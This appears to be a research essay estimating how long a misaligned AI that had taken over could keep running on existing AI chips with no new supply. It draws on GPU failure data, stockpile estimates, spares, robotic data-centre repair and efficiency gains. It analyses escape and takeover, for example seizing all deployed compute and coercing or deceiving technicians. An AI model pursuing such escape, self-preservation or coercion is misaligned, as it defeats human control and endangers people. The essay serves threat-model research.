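A much shorter estimate has circulated since 2024. Shilov's Tom's Hardware article, *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, cites an unnamed AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The architect expected GPUs to last one to two years, and three at most, when busy 60–70% of the time, as is usual for AI work in cloud data centres. Shilov could not verify the architect's identity but thought the claim had merit because modern GPUs give off 700 watts or more of heat.

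In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* (June 2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke traced the quotation to a post by an anonymous investor. It seems to come from an interview arranged by a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour for their opinions, which gives them a reason to sound confident. The architect said, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most", and Goedecke points out that someone who knew Google's actual failure rates would probably have quoted them.

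The claim also conflicts with the 9% annual rate from Llama 3 in Shilov's own article. For half of all GPUs to fail within two years, the permanent failure rate would have to average about 29% a year. The Llama 3 rate is only about a third of that, even though it counts interruptions. At 9% a year, three-quarters of the GPUs would still be working after three years.

Goedecke cites two statements against the claim. Google said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at "100% utilization", and the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which date from 2020. These statements show that long service is possible, but they don't give the share of the original chips that survived. Google's oldest TPUs could be the lucky survivors of a larger group, and AWS could have replaced many GPUs inside servers that it never retired. Goedecke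 similarly notes that AWS may have a store of unused A100s to draw on.

The Titan data are better evidence because they include the GPUs that failed. Goedecke looks only at the bottom cage because he considers the higher ones poorly cooled. Over 95% of GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the cage's best positions and a little over 60% in its worst. Leaving out the higher cages makes overall survival look higher than it was, but the best-cooled GPUs are the relevant ones for an owner trying to make chips last. It is reasonable to expect most well-cooled GPUs to last six years or more. Fifteen or twenty years may well be possible, but no large group of GPUs has run that long under heavy use.

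### Physical, economic and accounting life

People who argue about how long GPUs last often mean different things by "last". A chip's physical life ends when it fails and nobody can repair it. Its economic life ends when its owner would do better to replace it. Its accounting life is the period over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its books, typically five to six years for the servers of large cloud companies.

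A chip's economic life can be much shorter than its physical life. Goedecke notes that Nvidia's B100 reportedly draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. A company that cannot get more electricity could therefore do two and a half times as much computing by replacing its A100s, even if they all still work perfectly. Oak Ridge likewise retired Titan in favour of its successor, Summit, when Titan was still the twelfth-fastest supercomputer in the world. By Wang and colleagues' figures, only 6% of jobs on Titan failed in its last year, down from 19% in 2015, partly because users had become more skilled.

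An AI that could get no new chips could keep using the ones it had until they physically failed. If power were scarce, it could run its most efficient chips and keep the others in reserve, switched off, which slows most kinds of ageing considerably. Heninger's estimate of 5 to 7 years is close to the usual accounting life of chips and is probably too low for their physical life.

The architect in Shilov's article accepted that GPUs last longer if they do less, but cloud companies run them hard to earn back their money while the chips are still valuable. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would gain by running them less hard, unless it needed all its computing power at once, for instance during an open conflict.

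### Why newer accelerators may not last as long

Titan's GPUs drew up to 235 watts each, about a third of the 700 watts that Shilov gives for modern ones. More power means more heat and larger currents, and according to Black's equation, both shorten the life of a chip's wiring. The wires have also become thinner with each process node, which raises the current density further.

Racks also draw more power than they used to. A Titan cabinet held 96 GPUs and drew about 40 kilowatts, while Nvidia's GB200 rack, introduced in 2024, has 72 GPUs and draws about 120. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so these racks use liquid cooling. Liquid can keep chips cooler and at a steadier temperature than Titan's air did, which should make them last longer. But liquid cooling adds pumps and seals that also wear out, and a chip overheats quickly if the flow stops.

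Memory is the third concern. Thousands of tiny vertical connections join the chips in each HBM stack, beside the hottest part of the package, and newer accelerators carry more and taller stacks. To compensate, designers add spare connections as well as the spare memory rows. It is not yet known how well this works over many years. The first GB200 racks have been running for only about two years, and Titan's GPUs ran for nearly three before their failures began to climb.

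## How fast a stock of chips would shrink without new supply

Even without a measured lifetime for modern accelerators, we can work out what each plausible failure rate would mean for L, the time an AI could keep running well enough to work on its own chip supply after deliveries stopped.

### Steady losses

Suppose that a fixed fraction λ of the working chips fails permanently each year, whatever their age. If the AI starts with N₀ chips, the number still working after t years is

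N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt)

At a constant annual failure rate λ, the stock's half-life is ln 2/λ years, which is about 23 years at 3%, 7.7 years at 9% and 4 years at 17%. All three rates are based on interruptions to Meta's training runs, so they probably overstate permanent failure, at least for young chips.

An AI that could manage with one chip in 1,000 would not run short until its stock had halved about ten times. That would take 77 years at a failure rate of 9% a year, and 230 years at 3%. Both figures assume that a chip's chance of failing doesn't depend on its age, which must stop being true at some point. The 230-year figure is not credible, because solder cracks and insulation breaks down long before then.

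### Wear-out

Engineers often describe wear-out with a Weibull curve, which gives the share of chips still working at age t as

S(t) = e^(−(t/η)^k)

Here η (eta) is the age by which 63% of the chips have failed, and k controls how the failure rate changes with age. With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, as before. With k = 3 it rises with the square of a chip's age. If k = 3 and η = 10 years, 88% of the chips survive for 5 years, 37% for 10 and 3% for 15.

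These values are illustrative, and no one has measured them for accelerators, but k = 3 isn't extreme. On Titan, the rate at which GPUs lost their connection rose with about the fourth power of their age, which corresponds to k = 5.

On this curve, only one chip in 1,000 would fail in the first year. Assuming that losses continued at that rate would give a half-life of almost 700 years, when the true one is just under nine. The GPUs at Delta were at most two and a half years old, so their low replacement rates fit a long-lived stock and a stock that will collapse in its second decade about equally well.

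A half-life is also a poor guide to how many chips will still work later. Steady losses of 7.8% a year give the same half-life as this Weibull curve, but after 20 years 21% of the chips would still work, compared with one in 3,000 under the Weibull curve.

Real stocks would last longer than the single curve suggests, because some chips last longer than others. If 5% of them sit in cool, clean places and have an η of 20 years, nearly 2% of the whole stock would still work after 20 years. That is over fifty times as many as without these durable chips, which would make up almost all the survivors. The number of chips still working late in the decline therefore depends much more on the best-kept chips than on the average one.

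### The size of the stock

Estimates of the world's AI computing power come mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* database combines company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and states the total in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 on 8-bit numbers, so a chip that is 2.3 times as fast at that counts as 2.3 H100e. The database counts chips on delivery and doesn't subtract retired ones. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

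Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were operating, assuming a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total grew at that pace through 2026, customers had bought about 46 million H100e by early December and had about 37 million running.

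*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts more than 60 very large sites at about 12 million H100e in July, or 27% of deployed computing power, which implies a higher total of about 44 million. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction, so the implied total may be too high.

This example assumes that an AI controls 40 million H100e, a round number, on the day the last new chip arrives. The table shows how much would be left.

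| Years without new chips | Steady loss, 3% a year | Steady loss, 9% a year | Steady loss, 17% a year | Wear-out (k = 3, η = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 million | 26 million | 17 million | 35 million |
| 10 | 30 million | 16 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| 15 | 26 million | 10 million | 3 million | 1.4 million |
| 20 | 22 million | 7 million | 1.3 million | 13,000 |
| 25 | 19 million | 4 million | 600,000 | 7 |

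For the first five years, more chips remain under the wear-out curve than under any of the other three. By year 15 it leaves the fewest, and by year 25 almost none are left.

On the wear-out curve, the size of the starting stock makes surprisingly little difference to how long the AI has. If it needs at least 10,000 H100e and starts with 40 million, it has about 20 years. Starting with 80 million would add only seven months, because after 20 years more than half of the remaining chips fail each year. Making the chips last 20% longer, by raising η from 10 to 12 years, would add four years. With steady losses, doubling the stock always adds one half-life, which is 7.7 years at a loss rate of 9% a year. So whether today's rapid growth in chip sales gives a future AI much more time depends mostly on whether chips wear out at about the same age.

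Many of the chips might fail at around the same time, because most of them are about the same age. In a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of the chips are less than a year old and 84% are less than two. An AI that lost its supply of new chips now would start with nearly new hardware, which would help at first, but it would have few older chips from which to learn when the rest were likely to fail.

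The example favours the AI by assuming it controls all the world's AI chips. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the United States has 72% of the computing power sold since 2022. An AI that took over a single company, or one that people were still fighting, might hold only a small part of the total. People could also cut off or destroy some of the data centres, and neither curve includes those losses.

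### How many copies the chips could run

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers together used about 6 million H100e in December 2025, from about 600,000 at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 computing for research and training and the rest to serve around a billion users. So something like 900,000 H100e was enough to serve them, though few were using it at any one moment. In the example, the stock stays above 900,000 H100e for over 40 years at a steady 9% loss rate and for more than 15 years on the wear-out curve.

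A working agent uses more computing than a person who asks an AI an occasional question. How many agents a chip can run depends on the model and on how fast each agent has to be, since running more at once raises total output but slows each one down. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, has a benchmark that replays the recorded work of coding agents to find the largest number a system can run at once at an acceptable speed.

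A cautious assumption is that each AI copy able to do a skilled person's work needs a whole server of eight H100s. The full stock of 40 million H100e would then run 5 million copies, and the 10,000 H100e in the earlier calculation would run 1,250. If each copy needed only one chip, the full stock would run 40 million copies, about as many as the tens of millions of human workers Cotra guesses today's AI needs.

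Counting in H100e probably understates how well the newest chips can run agents, because that depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

The minimum stock used to calculate L has to be large enough to run all the copies the AI needs to rebuild a chip industry, not just one copy. Nobody knows whether that takes a thousand copies or ten million. If a steady 9% of chips failed each year, L would be about a century longer for a thousand copies than for ten million. If failures followed the wear-out curve and each copy needed eight chips, the AI could keep a thousand copies running for about 20 years but could never run ten million.

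### Inventories, spares and reserves

An AI could also draw on hardware outside the stock in use. These possible reserves differ enormously in how much time they would add.

Uninstalled inventory is the simplest source of replacement chips. The gap between chips sold and chips running was about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025 and, by the same extrapolation, about 9 million a year later. At a steady loss of 9% a year, 9 million H100e would replace just under three years of failures in a working stock of 37 million. Few of these chips are likely to be surplus, because owners have a strong reason to install chips as soon as they can. Sevilla (2026) reports in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI services appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to provide them.

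Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that a cluster of a million GPUs, or 125,000 servers, would have about 20 server failures an hour. If replacing a server takes a day, the operator needs 20 × 24 = 480 spares, less than 0.4% of the cluster. Even if it takes several days, the cost stays below 1%. This supports the article's conclusion that breakdowns won't stop companies from training on ever larger clusters, but it assumes that failed servers can be replaced, so it doesn't show how long a cluster would last without new supply.

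The calculation assumes "continuous replenishment" of the spares. Without it, the 480 spare servers would last one day, and a 1% pool would last less than three days. There would be 175,000 failures in a year, which is more than the number of servers, so the calculation works only if most failed servers return to service. Most would, because the failure rate comes from interruptions in the Llama 3 training run, many of which needed no new hardware. If 3% of the GPUs failed permanently each year, a 1% pool would last about four months.

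Idle chips could replace some of those that fail. The large sites that Epoch AI tracks typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If the unused 20–40% were all working chips on standby, which is too optimistic, they would cover between two and a half and six years of losses at 9% a year.

An AI could also create a reserve by switching off most of its chips. Under the wear-out curve, a chip works for 8.9 years on average. If the AI in the example ran only 1 million H100e at a time and replaced failed chips from the other 39 million in storage, the stock would last about 350 years. If it ran all 40 million from the start, only 1 million would be left after 15 or 16 years. The 350-year figure assumes that storage does no harm, but some capacitors dry out on the shelf and contacts corrode, and no one has stored accelerators for long enough to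 know how many would start up after thirty years. Even so, storage could add far more time than any realistic increase in the number of chips. However, the AI would give up nearly all its computing power in the years when it might need it most, particularly if it had living opponents.

A misaligned AI could also take over chips now doing other work. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers used less than 40% of the computing power then in operation. The rest did things like choosing advertisements or running other companies' models. An AI that escaped from OpenAI and took over all the computing power in operation could have increased its own about ninefold, or 26-fold if it had escaped from SpaceXAI. With no customers left, it could also use the chips that had been serving them. If the stock shrinks by 9% a year, starting with ten times as many chips adds nearly 26 years before it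 falls to a given size, but on the wear-out curve it adds only about two. While people are alive, the takeover would be hard to hide, because the chips' owners would notice that their work had stopped.

Salvage helps because a machine stops when any essential part fails, while its other parts may be fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the permanent failure rate is 3% a year for a machine's accelerators, 3% for its power supplies, 4% for its cooling and 2% for its network equipment. At steady rates, these failures would together stop 12% of the machines each year, and half would be gone in less than six years. If the AI could move good parts from dead machines into others, only the scarcest part, here the cooling, would limit the number of working machines, and it would take 17 years to lose half of them.

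Actual salvage would fall short of this. Parts usually fit only one design or a few, and a working HBM stack is hard to move from one package to another. Salvage also requires people or robots to do the work.

Consumer GPUs are the largest reserve by number, but each is less useful than any other type of chip in reserve. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards for personal computers each year, and Epoch AI's totals exclude them. Most have run under load for only a few hours a day, so they are less worn than their age suggests. But they have much less memory than data-centre accelerators and are scattered across millions of homes.

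### Two robots and a solar panel

In an online exchange in 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and a commenter called Noosphere89 argued about whether scavenging could keep an AI running. Noosphere89 had claimed that an AI's robots and solar-powered chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. Noosphere89 thought that if AI had not automated the economy before it took over, it would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots.

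Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The AI can start another copy of itself whenever the robots find another chip and panel, and the robots can build more robots from scavenged parts. Byrnes asked what would break within weeks or months. Solar cells work for 30 years, GPUs reportedly last for decades, and an AI that could get no more of them would keep them cool and free of dust. If one robot broke, another could repair it. On dexterity, Byrnes pointed out that students have built fingerless robots for $20,000 that can cook a meal under remote control.

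Noosphere89 answered that the power stations would fail and the grid would collapse within days. Byrnes had included the solar panel in the story to avoid this problem. Noosphere89 then said they had missed that the AI was off the grid, and agreed that an off-grid AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

Byrnes also conceded that everyone dying at once need not be realistic, and said he had used it as a simplification to find where the disagreement lay. He accepted that running a chip from a solar panel takes some work, because many home systems shut down when the grid does, although he thought a resourceful engineer could solve this with car batteries and common electronics. He also accepted that the growing population of AI copies would take a long time to become able to run a semiconductor industry, even one much simpler than today's.

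So the claim about weeks or months does not hold, at least for an AI with its own solar power. Noosphere89 still argued that an AI that has not yet automated the economy cannot take over quickly, and that the delay is valuable to people. The scavenging scenario doesn't address this argument, because it starts after everyone is dead.

Byrnes's guess that big data centres hold hundreds of millions of GPUs is also probably too high. The sales that Epoch AI lists from 2022 to 2024 add up to about 11 million accelerators. The total must have grown a great deal since then, but it is probably still in the tens of millions, because many newer chips count as two or more H100e each. Tens of millions would still be enough for the argument. Robots that doubled the number of working copies every six months would go from one copy to a million in ten years, or in forty years if each doubling took two years.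 Meanwhile, most of the chips they had yet to reach would be without power and would age slowly, unless water or fire damaged them.

In this scenario, the AI is most vulnerable at the start, when it has only one chip and two robots and a single fault could stop it for good. Today's robots also break down far more often than GPUs. But an AI that planned for this would start in many places. If each of ten outposts had a 50% chance of failing before it could make a second copy, and the failures were independent, the chance of all ten failing would be about 1 in 1,000. That estimate wouldn't hold if the outposts shared a robot design with a fault that could make them all fail.

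The most important assumption is that an AI needs perhaps one chip to match a person, including the computing it needs to learn as it works. Both sides had accepted this for the sake of argument, but the most capable models today need considerably more.

### The scarcest part, and what scattered chips cannot do

An AI that relies on salvage is limited by whichever part runs out first, which may not be the processor. Solar cells may last 30 years, but the batteries that power a machine at night usually last 10 to 15. Fans and pumps wear out because they have moving parts, and power supplies contain capacitors that age with heat. Most of these parts come from far simpler factories than chips do, and an AI with working robots might make crude versions of some of them or manage without them, for example by running only in daylight or slowing its chips until they needed no fan. Memory is harder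 to replace. HBM is made in separate fabs, needs advanced packaging, and is already a leading cause of faults. If it runs out first, the AI would be unable to use its remaining processors even if they still worked.

Network equipment matters more for models too large to fit on one chip. A model with two trillion parameters, the size Meta was training in its later job, takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs 25 of them, connected by fast links. The same model would need 84 consumer cards with 24 gigabytes each, and it would run very slowly if they were connected by ordinary network cables. An AI with only scavenged cards could use smaller models that fit on one card or a few, if those models were still capable enough for the work.

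Training a large new model is harder still, because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step. The clusters that can do this are concentrated in relatively few places. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly one hundred data centres in its database hold 46% of the world's deployed AI computing power, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Each needs its own switches and cooling plant, and they draw from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, far more than a few salvaged solar panels could supply. An AI that lost these sites could still have millions of working chips, but it would have to design a chip industry using its existing models, perhaps trained further on small groups of machines.

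## Repair work in data centres and how much of it robots can do

Salvaging parts from dead machines and bringing stored chips into service take physical work, which technicians do in today's data centres. Without them, a fault that now takes an hour to fix, such as a loose cable, could put a working chip out of use for good. The stock of usable chips would then shrink faster than it would from permanent failures alone. How much faster depends on how much of the repair work software already does, how much robots could take over, and how much an AI could do without.

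### One repair, step by step

Suppose that one GPU in a server stops responding. The repair usually goes like this, ending early if a step fixes the fault:

| Step | What happens | Software or hands |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring software notices errors or silence from the GPU | Software |
| Isolation | The scheduler moves the server's work elsewhere and sends it no more | Software |
| Reset | The GPU restarts, then the whole server | Software, unless the remote controls have failed too |
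| Diagnosis | Test programs exercise the GPU, its memory and its links | Mostly software, but sometimes a technician has to swap parts to find the bad one |
| Reseating | A technician pulls a part out and pushes it back in to restore contact | Hands |
| Replacement | A technician fits a spare part or a whole spare server | Hands |
| Testing | The server runs a trial workload before it returns to service | Software |
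| Return | The faulty part goes back to its manufacturer for repair or scrapping | Hands, transport and a factory |

Most faults never need physical repair. On the Delta supercomputer, resets and reboots cleared most of the GPU errors that needed action. Software can also work around a bad part left in place. One cluster of thousands of Facebook servers cut its rate of memory errors by 67% by no longer using areas of memory with repeated faults (Meza, 2018, *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures*).

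Even replacing hardware involves mostly software steps. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) lists ten steps for a robot to replace a computing unit in space. Only the middle four need the robot's arm, which grips the old unit, pulls it out, inspects the empty bay and latches the new unit in. The other six include checking that the spare is compatible, moving the unit's work elsewhere, shutting off power and coolant, and testing the result.

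### The parts around the chips

A working accelerator can be useless because something around it has failed. Data travel between servers as light through glass fibres, and a plug-in transceiver at each end converts between light and electrical signals. Dust on a fibre or a badly seated transceiver can make the link fail intermittently until someone cleans, reseats or replaces the part.

Fans and pumps have bearings that wear out. Liquid coolant needs filters, as well as additives to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth, and a leak can shut down a whole rack. Power supplies and disks also fail, though operators usually install extra ones so that a single failure doesn't interrupt service. Backup batteries need replacing every few years, but an AI that could tolerate an occasional power cut could do without them.

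Turyshev's design for a one-megawatt data centre assumes about 70 unplanned replacements a year. About a third of these (24) are 5-kilowatt computing units. The rest include 21 storage modules, 10 transceivers and only one or two pumps. The rates are design assumptions, not measurements, and some of the parts, such as solar panels, are needed only in orbit.

### How many technicians

Operators rarely publish how many technicians they employ per megawatt or per server, so staffing has to be estimated from the amount of work. Turyshev's design needs 560 to 700 hours of robot work per megawatt per year. If people did the same work at the same pace, a 100-megawatt site would need about 40 people, each working 1,600 hours a year.

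Most of that work is planned replacement of old hardware with new, which would end when the supply of new chips ended. Unplanned repairs take only 87 to 172 hours per megawatt a year, or 5 to 11 people for a 100-megawatt site. If the 40 million H100e in the earlier example drew a kilowatt each, repairing them would take roughly 2,000 to 4,000 people.

Data centres on Earth probably need more people for repairs than this. They have chillers and electrical plant that need their own specialists. Turyshev also assumes hardware built for quick replacement, and the 87 to 172 hours leave out travel, waiting and failed attempts. But even ten times as many people would be a tiny fraction of the tens of millions Cotra guesses today's AI needs. An AI that depended on people only for repairs would need to hire, deceive or coerce relatively few of them.

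### Robots on trial in 2026

Meta is testing several robots on real maintenance tasks. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers, reports that two Watney Robotics machines, each with two arms, have worked on cabling in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Meta is also trying out a Kinova arm to switch servers off and on. At its Prometheus site in Ohio, it is testing ABB machines to reseat components. Techstrong IT describes these as four-wheeled robots with six-axis arms. The robots work under human supervision and are slower than technicians.

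Simpler robots also have trouble. According to TechRepublic, Meta's inventory robots struggle with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't distinguish red indicator lights from green ones. Workers have to move some machines between buildings by hand. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the newest hardware.

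One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping system could eliminate up to 80% of the workload in some roles. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* turned this into a worry that robots could replace 80% of technicians, a much bigger claim. The worker's estimate is a guess about a system that doesn't work well enough yet. Meta says it needs more workers.

A former Google employee who had worked on data-centre reliability wrote in an online discussion that it is extremely hard to get a robot to reseat optical cables reliably. The former employee thought an advanced AI could solve the problem, but doubted it would bother while people did the work so cheaply. Another participant replied that it wouldn't matter if robots took ten times as long as people, provided they were reliable.

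That seems right about speed. If robots took ten times as long as Turyshev assumes, and each worked 3,500 hours a year, 25 to 50 of them could handle the unplanned repairs at a 100-megawatt site. Reliability is harder to achieve, because a robot can create a new fault during a repair by knocking a neighbouring cable loose.

*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft, proposes data centres in which software directs robots to repair the hardware. Data Center Dynamics describes one of Microsoft's prototypes, whose gripper slides between optical cables, gently parts them and takes hold of a single transceiver. *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding* (2025), also from Microsoft, explains that thin cables are particularly difficult to handle because they change shape when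 touched. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced many pilots and demonstrations "but no provable working solution".

The robots in most demand so far only observe. Fortune (2026) reports a surge of interest from data centres in Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots, which patrol and provide video surveillance. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) forecast in January that basic handling tasks would become partly autonomous within two to four years. Earlier plans have produced little. The data-centre company Switch announced a robotics business in 2020, but Data Center Dynamics later found that references to it were gone from the company's website.

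Operators can also redesign the data centre to suit the robot. SoftBank's *Inside Look* (2025) describes a server rack without cables, in which a robot installs a server just by pushing it into place. Metal clips on the server connect to a power bar at the back, and the optical and coolant connectors join automatically even if slightly out of line. A lifting robot finds the right slot with a camera, QR codes and lasers. In December 2025, SoftBank planned to test the system at a data centre under construction in Tomakomai, in northern Japan.

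Such a rack would suit an AI with plenty of spare servers better than one that relies on salvaged parts. The rack's robot can remove a server with one dead GPU, but something else has to open the server and recover the seven working ones. Turyshev recommends stripping failed units for reusable motors, controllers and connectors, since this takes little equipment. But salvage is varied work on parts in unpredictable condition, and Turyshev considers even free-form cable routing speculative for a fully autonomous robot.

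### Leaving broken parts in place

In spring 2018, Microsoft's Project Natick team lowered a data centre in a sealed container 117 feet to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years, where nobody could repair it. It held 864 servers in 12 racks, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead*. Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports that the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land.

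This ratio comes from 6 failures among 855 servers at sea (0.7%) and 8 among 135 on land (5.9%), according to a comment under Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*. TechRadar reports eight failures at sea, but that would make the ratio about one-sixth, so six is probably correct. With so few failures, the true advantage could be anywhere from about threefold to 25-fold, even if chance is the only source of error.

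Before the test, Microsoft's team suspected that oxygen, humidity, changes in temperature and people bumping into equipment contributed to failures on land. If they were right, technicians cause some of the faults they fix, and a hall that nobody enters would have fewer faults. But Natick's servers were new and used reprogrammable chips called FPGAs rather than today's hotter AI accelerators.

The capacity lost to an unrepaired fault depends on how much equipment stops working along with the broken part. The table shows the share of computing capacity that would remain without repairs if each failure rate stayed constant. Failure rates rise as hardware wears out, so the ten-year figures are too high.

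| Assumption | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of GPUs fail a year, and each failure stops only that GPU | 94% | 86% | 74% |
| 3% of GPUs fail a year, and each failure stops a server of eight | 62% | 30% | 9% |
| 12% of computing units fail a year, as Turyshev assumes | 79% | 55% | 30% |
| Servers fail at the rate seen in Natick's two years | 99% | 98% | 97% |

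When one of a server's eight GPUs dies but the rest of the server still runs, keeping the other seven at work is mostly a software problem. After ten years, doing so would leave the AI with about eight times as much computing power as abandoning each server at its first GPU failure. An AI without technicians could therefore gain a great deal by reorganising its work around dead parts, even before it had any capable robots.

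### What robots and crews add in orbit

Data centres in orbit, which several companies have proposed, would face the same choice because sending a technician there is expensive. Turyshev compares five arrangements: no servicing, robots alone, robots with an occasional emergency visit, robots with crews who come for 30 to 90 days, and robots with permanent technicians. Without servicing, broken hardware stays in place until the operator replaces a whole 100-kilowatt section, which Turyshev considers acceptable only while failures are few. In the other four, robots do all the routine work, and any technicians sent deal with what the robots can't fix.

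On-site technicians add little capacity. If one fault a year disables 10% of the data centre and takes 90 days to repair, average capacity over the year is 97.5%. If a technician on site fixes it in one day, the average rises to 99.97%. A company selling computing time might pay well for that difference, but it would matter little to an AI trying to survive.

An AI could also put up with clumsier robots than a company could. Turyshev wants no more than one operation in 1,000 to need help from outside the data centre, and calculates that showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. But if robots botched 1% of the 70 unplanned replacements per megawatt each year, and each botched job left a 5-kilowatt unit out of use, the data centre would lose only 0.35% of its capacity a year. The loss would be much larger if a robot caused a coolant leak or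 blocked an aisle.

The robots also need repair. If each of four robots works 95% of the time and any two are enough, Turyshev's formula implies that at least two will be working 99.95% of the time. This assumes that the robots fail independently, but a fault in shared software could stop all four at once. Turyshev therefore keeps people in reserve for unfamiliar faults, and estimates that a one-gigawatt facility would need about 20 to 25 technicians. At that rate, 40 gigawatts of data centres would need about 900 technicians.

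### How long a data centre could run unattended

Nobody has tested how long a large AI data centre would run without maintenance. If the electricity supply failed, most sites would stop as soon as their backup power ran out. If the power stayed on, a cooling failure would probably be the first thing to shut a site down, well before most of its chips had failed. Densely packed chips overheat within minutes when coolant stops flowing. They normally shut down before they are damaged, but one fault can stop hundreds of them together.

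A site that cools itself by evaporating water might stop within days of losing its water supply. One that recirculates its coolant could last much longer, especially with duplicate pumps. Turyshev assumes that 4% of pumps fail each year. If each cooling loop has two pumps and needs only one, the share of loops that have lost both after t years is (1 − e^(−0.04t))², which is 3% after five years and 11% after ten. With one pump per loop, the shares would be 18% after five years and 33% after ten. Leaks, clogged filters and worn bearings would make the real figures worse.

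A typical AI data centre with secure power and recirculating coolant could probably run for months without maintenance, and perhaps for a few years at falling capacity. One designed to run unattended, with sealed halls, duplicate pumps and software that isolates single chips, might last a decade. Both estimates are rough, since Natick ran for only two years and on less demanding hardware. A robot that could change pumps and filters would keep a data centre running longer than one that could replace GPUs. Pumps and filters are also larger and easier to grip than optical cables, and by Turyshev's figures, a 100-megawatt site would need only about 160 unplanned pump replacements a year.

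## Doing the same work with fewer chips

If a data centre loses half its chips, better software can make up some of the lost output by getting more from each remaining chip. This is the reply to premise 2. Algorithmic efficiency can improve in training, so that developers reach the same capability with less computation, or in running, so that a finished model of that capability needs less computation per task. An AI without new chips could keep using the models it had, so it would depend mainly on running efficiency. Training efficiency would matter if it trained new models, including smaller ones to replace the old.

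### Efficiency gains against chip failures

Suppose efficiency grows at a rate g while chips fail at the steady rate λ. The work the stock can do, measured in chips at their original efficiency, is then

E(t) = N₀ × e^(gt) × e^(−λt) = N₀ × e^((g − λ)t)

The stock does more work each year as long as g is larger than λ. If efficiency triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1. At a 9% loss rate, 91% of the chips still work after a year and each does three times as much, so total output grows 2.7-fold. After five years, the remaining 64% of the chips together do 155 times the work of the original stock. Efficiency would need to rise by only about 9% a year to keep total output constant.

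On the wear-out curve, the loss rate keeps rising, so it eventually exceeds any constant g. With the values used earlier (k = 3, η = 10 years), gains of 9% a year would exceed the loss rate for five and a half years, and a yearly tripling would exceed it for 19 years.

The formula also assumes that efficiency can keep growing at the same rate. If it tripled every year, it would grow 59,000-fold in ten years. If a human-level copy needs eight H100s today, one H100 could then run more than 7,000 copies, which is hard to believe. The AI's gain therefore depends on how much total improvement is still possible, as well as on g.

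### How fast training has become cheaper

Researchers usually estimate training efficiency from records of when past models came out, how well they performed and how much computation their training took. They then work out how much less computation later models needed to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed had halved about every eight months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which gives a g of about 1.0.

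Anson Ho has since raised the estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This includes gains from better data and from later stages of training. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. The 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that without this assumption the growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

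At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers reduce the training computation needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Its estimate of 60-fold per year depends on subjective weights, and Ho lists the same author's more cautious overall guess of 20-fold.

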